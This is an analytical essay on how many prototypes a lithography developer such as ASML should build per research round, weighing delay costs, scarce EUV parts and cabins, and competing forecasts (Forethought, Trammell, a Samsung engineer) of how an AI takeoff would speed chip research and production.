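If a month of delay costs $500 million and a prototype costs $20 million, the developer should run 19 branches in each 12-month round. Compared with ten branches, this saves about five weeks, worth roughly $630 million, and costs about $160 million more. Halving the round to six months while keeping ten branches would save almost seven months, worth $3.4 billion. With six-month rounds, the best number of branches also falls to 16. So even when delay is this expensive, a developer should look for ways to shorten the round before adding the last few branches.

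A takeoff could also reduce the value of succeeding now. If AI systems will be able to design a much better light source next year, today's design may earn money for only a year or two before chipmakers want its successor. The value of success in the formula should include only what the developer gains over that period. Faster progress can shorten the time a particular design is useful, even as it makes each month more valuable.

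### Prototypes and production need the same parts

ASML has the money to build more prototypes today, but suitable space, parts and people are harder to find. The company spent about €1.3 billion on research and development in the second quarter of 2026 and another €1.1 billion buying back shares. The buyback alone would have paid for about 60 prototypes at the $20 million each assumed in the examples.

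ASML builds EUV machines in separate clean-room cabins. The Next Web's *ASML plans to build EUV machines 30% faster* says the company is reorganising the cabins so that all the space goes to production rather than research. This is the outlet's summary, and it quotes no one saying that development will suffer. Fouquet told analysts the same week that ASML was not sacrificing its supply of High NA machines to make room for others.

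The company is also cutting the time it takes to build and test a machine from about 22 weeks to 15 or 16, partly by testing less. At that rate, one cabin could produce about 3.4 machines a year, so a prototype that occupied the cabin for a year would displace about $670 million of sales. If the prototype itself cost $300 million, as in the earlier example of a complete tool, its full cost would be about $1 billion. Success would have to be worth almost $4 billion before a second prototype was worth considering.

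This calculation applies only if cabins limit production, but in 2025 the limit was the optics. According to the company's annual report for that year, the capacity of Carl Zeiss SMT, which makes the mirrors, limited ASML's output of lithography tools (James 2026, *Zeiss expands German site that caps ASML's EUV scanner output*). Zeiss is expanding, but the first new building opened four years after work on the site began. A prototype that used a full set of EUV mirrors would probably delay a machine that a customer had already ordered.

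A light source on its own needs fewer of these parts. ASML develops its sources in San Diego, so they do not take up cabins in the Netherlands. Developers would also need specialists to run the tests, and ASML already has trouble finding enough engineers in the Netherlands. Some of the people who could diagnose a faulty prototype may be needed to install customers' machines.

During a takeoff, competition for parts could cancel much of the effect of urgency. If compute becomes ten times as valuable, so does a mirror that could have gone into a production machine. In the pass/fail example, suppose such parts account for $5 million of each prototype's $20 million cost. If the value of both success and the parts rises tenfold, each prototype costs $65 million, and the best number of prototypes rises from 11 to 16 instead of 21. If all of the cost is for parts that production also needs, the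 best number stays at 11.

Developers can reduce this competition by building prototypes from parts that production doesn't use. A mirror too flawed for printing chips might still be good enough for testing a new mount. An AI system could help find such parts, or schedule prototypes to use a cabin when it is free between two production machines. The savings would be modest, but they would reduce the cost that rises most in a takeoff.

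### The case for rapid growth

Forethought makes the strongest case that AI could speed up the whole chain. It describes two feedback loops involving chips. In the chip technology loop, AI does the research now done at firms such as Nvidia, TSMC and ASML, and the resulting chips run better AI. In the chip production loop, AI and robots build more factories and chips.

The chip technology and chip production loops can each accelerate without outside help only if doubling the inputs more than doubles the output. Forethought estimates that each doubling of the resources spent on hardware research has historically led to about five doublings in the computing a dollar buys. It gives the chip technology loop about a 65% chance of accelerating by itself, and the chip production loop about 80%. It calls these numbers very rough, and they leave out obstacles such as regulation and war.

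The historical figure covers all research inputs, including prototypes and test equipment. Forethought acknowledges that the effect of thinking alone would be smaller. If doubling only the thinking has a fraction w of the effect of doubling everything, the result would be 5w doublings, and the loop would accelerate if w exceeded 20%. That threshold seems low, but w could fall over time. The first thousand AI engineers might find many improvements in existing data, while the next million might mostly wait for test results.

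Forethought expects new chip technology to take many months to reach factories and new factories to take years to build. It also points out that ASML's research takes longer to have an effect than chip design does. A factory can often start printing a new chip design straight away, but ASML has to build a new machine and a chipmaker has to install it. Early in a takeoff, AI might therefore add more compute by designing chips for existing tools than by designing new tools.

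*How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) finds that physical limits leave plenty of room for growth. It estimates that chips of the present kind could become about 200 times as energy-efficient, and entirely new kinds about a million times. Chip production could grow about 300,000-fold using energy available on Earth, assuming that AI's share of electricity rises 100-fold and solar power increases the total energy supply 3,000-fold. These limits don't show how many years each step would take.

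Faster fabrication would matter most for prototypes. Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* argues that AI could raise physical output about tenfold before robots replaced anyone. AI systems would watch people work, give them instructions and organise factories better. The best firms are already about three times as productive as the average one, and many office workers could move into manual jobs. The tenfold figure combines several guesses, but ASML's shorter build time shows that people can find large savings even in a highly specialised factory when they have a reason to look for them.

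Fully automated factories could then build more automated factories. Forethought thinks the number of robots might at first double in about a year. One reason is that American manufacturers produce goods each year worth about half as much as their buildings and equipment, which suggests a doubling time of about two years, and better management by AI would shorten this. The doubling time would halve after another one to five doublings, as robots became cheaper to make.

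This estimate is for manufacturing as a whole, and production of EUV optics may expand much more slowly. Even if the number of robots doubled every year, the output of EUV machines could not double as quickly if the mirrors still depended on a process that takes longer to copy. But the argument holds even if some industries grow more slowly at first. If AI made most other goods cheap, companies could put far more people and equipment into the few processes that remained slow.

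### The ceiling on parallel research

Trammell agrees that automating research will probably lead to a technological explosion, but he questions the usual models' assumption that doubling the number of researchers always speeds up progress by the same proportion. He gives the example of engineers trying to double a robot factory's productivity. No number of engineers could do it in ten minutes, because they would have to find improvements, install them and test them over several rounds.

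He calls the tools that let people work on a problem in parallel "parallelization technology". At any time, useful research effort is limited by whichever is scarcer, researchers or these tools. An accurate simulator of the factory would let more people contribute at once, because engineers could test many changes at the same time. For light sources, more test stands and better sensors would have a similar effect.

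Trammell's model has three cases. If parallelization technology improves at least as fast as research effort grows, the usual forecast of an explosion holds. If it improves more slowly than research effort grows but still faster than technology in general, the explosion is slower. If it improves only fast enough to support steady exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate, but growth will not keep accelerating.

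The table of 12-month rounds gives a small example of such a ceiling, because building more prototypes can make the search at most five times as fast as building one. If a better simulator raised each prototype's success chance from 20% to 50%, one branch would take 24 months instead of 60, and three branches would take less than 14. If the simulator could also replace some of the physical rounds, the time could fall below 12 months.

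Trammell doesn't know which of the three cases applies. He says people have barely studied the question, and suggests giving larger and larger teams of AI agents the same software problem to see when extra agents stop helping. This experiment would be harder with lithography tools because every trial needs hardware. Developers could start with FPGAs, because loading a new design onto one costs almost nothing.

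### The case for slow growth

An engineer at a Samsung chip factory estimates that AI would have a much smaller effect on chip production. In this estimate, an AI that can do all office work at ten times human speed would increase the growth rate of chip output by only 20% to 30% over the next two to three years. For advanced chips, growth would rise from 14% a year to between 16.8% and 18.2%. After three years, output would be about 8% to 11% higher than without the AI.

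When a factory is learning to make a new chip, each wafer goes through thousands of steps, and a change in one can cause defects hundreds of steps later. Engineers have to process real wafers to find these faults, which can take months each time. AI can analyse the results quickly but has to wait for the wafers. Humanoid robots would add little, because machines already do nearly all the work in advanced factories apart from repairs and maintenance.

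The engineer describes the 20% to 30% as a guess based on experience, and it covers only a short period. Forethought also expects new factories to take years, so both views could be right about the first three years and still lead to very different forecasts for the tenth. ASML's plans suggest that the output of EUV machines could rise by about 70% between 2026 and 2028 without any such AI. That is faster than the sceptical case implies, since part of that case is that this output is hard to raise quickly. The engineer would reconsider if AI helped ASML reach more than 200 machines a year within two years.

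### Where the three positions disagree

Forethought, Trammell and the Samsung engineer do not estimate how many prototypes a developer should build. But their forecasts depend on three factors that also affect the best number: the length of a round, the quality of simulation and whether AI expands fabrication.

A new manufacturing process might need six rounds of test wafers. If each round takes four months of processing and two of analysis, the work takes three years. AI that made analysis instant would shorten it to two years. Engineers could shorten it further only by processing wafers faster or using fewer rounds. A simulator that removed three of the six rounds would then cut the total to one year. Forethought expects AI to shorten many of these delays as technology improves, but the engineer expects most of the physical delays to remain.

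The engineer would also change their mind if AI could predict yield accurately without test wafers, but doubts that anyone can simulate so many interacting steps. Trammell claims only that progress would depend on tools of this kind, not that such a simulator is likely. Developers can gather evidence on this before a takeoff by recording how well simulations predict real test results.

The best number of prototypes depends most on whether AI expands fabrication. Suppose a success is worth $10 billion in a takeoff. If scarce parts raise the cost of a prototype to $100 million, a developer who needs only one success should build 14. If robots and cheaper parts lower the cost to $5 million, the developer should build 27. When better performance keeps adding value and the spread, b, is $1 billion, the best number is 10 at the higher cost and 200 at the lower cost.

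Forethought expects AI to automate thinking before physical work, so for part of a takeoff designs would be plentiful while mirrors, cabins and skilled technicians were still scarce. Developers would then have good reason to choose their prototypes carefully. If factories began to expand as quickly as Forethought thinks possible later in the same takeoff, those developers could build many designs they had previously left unbuilt.
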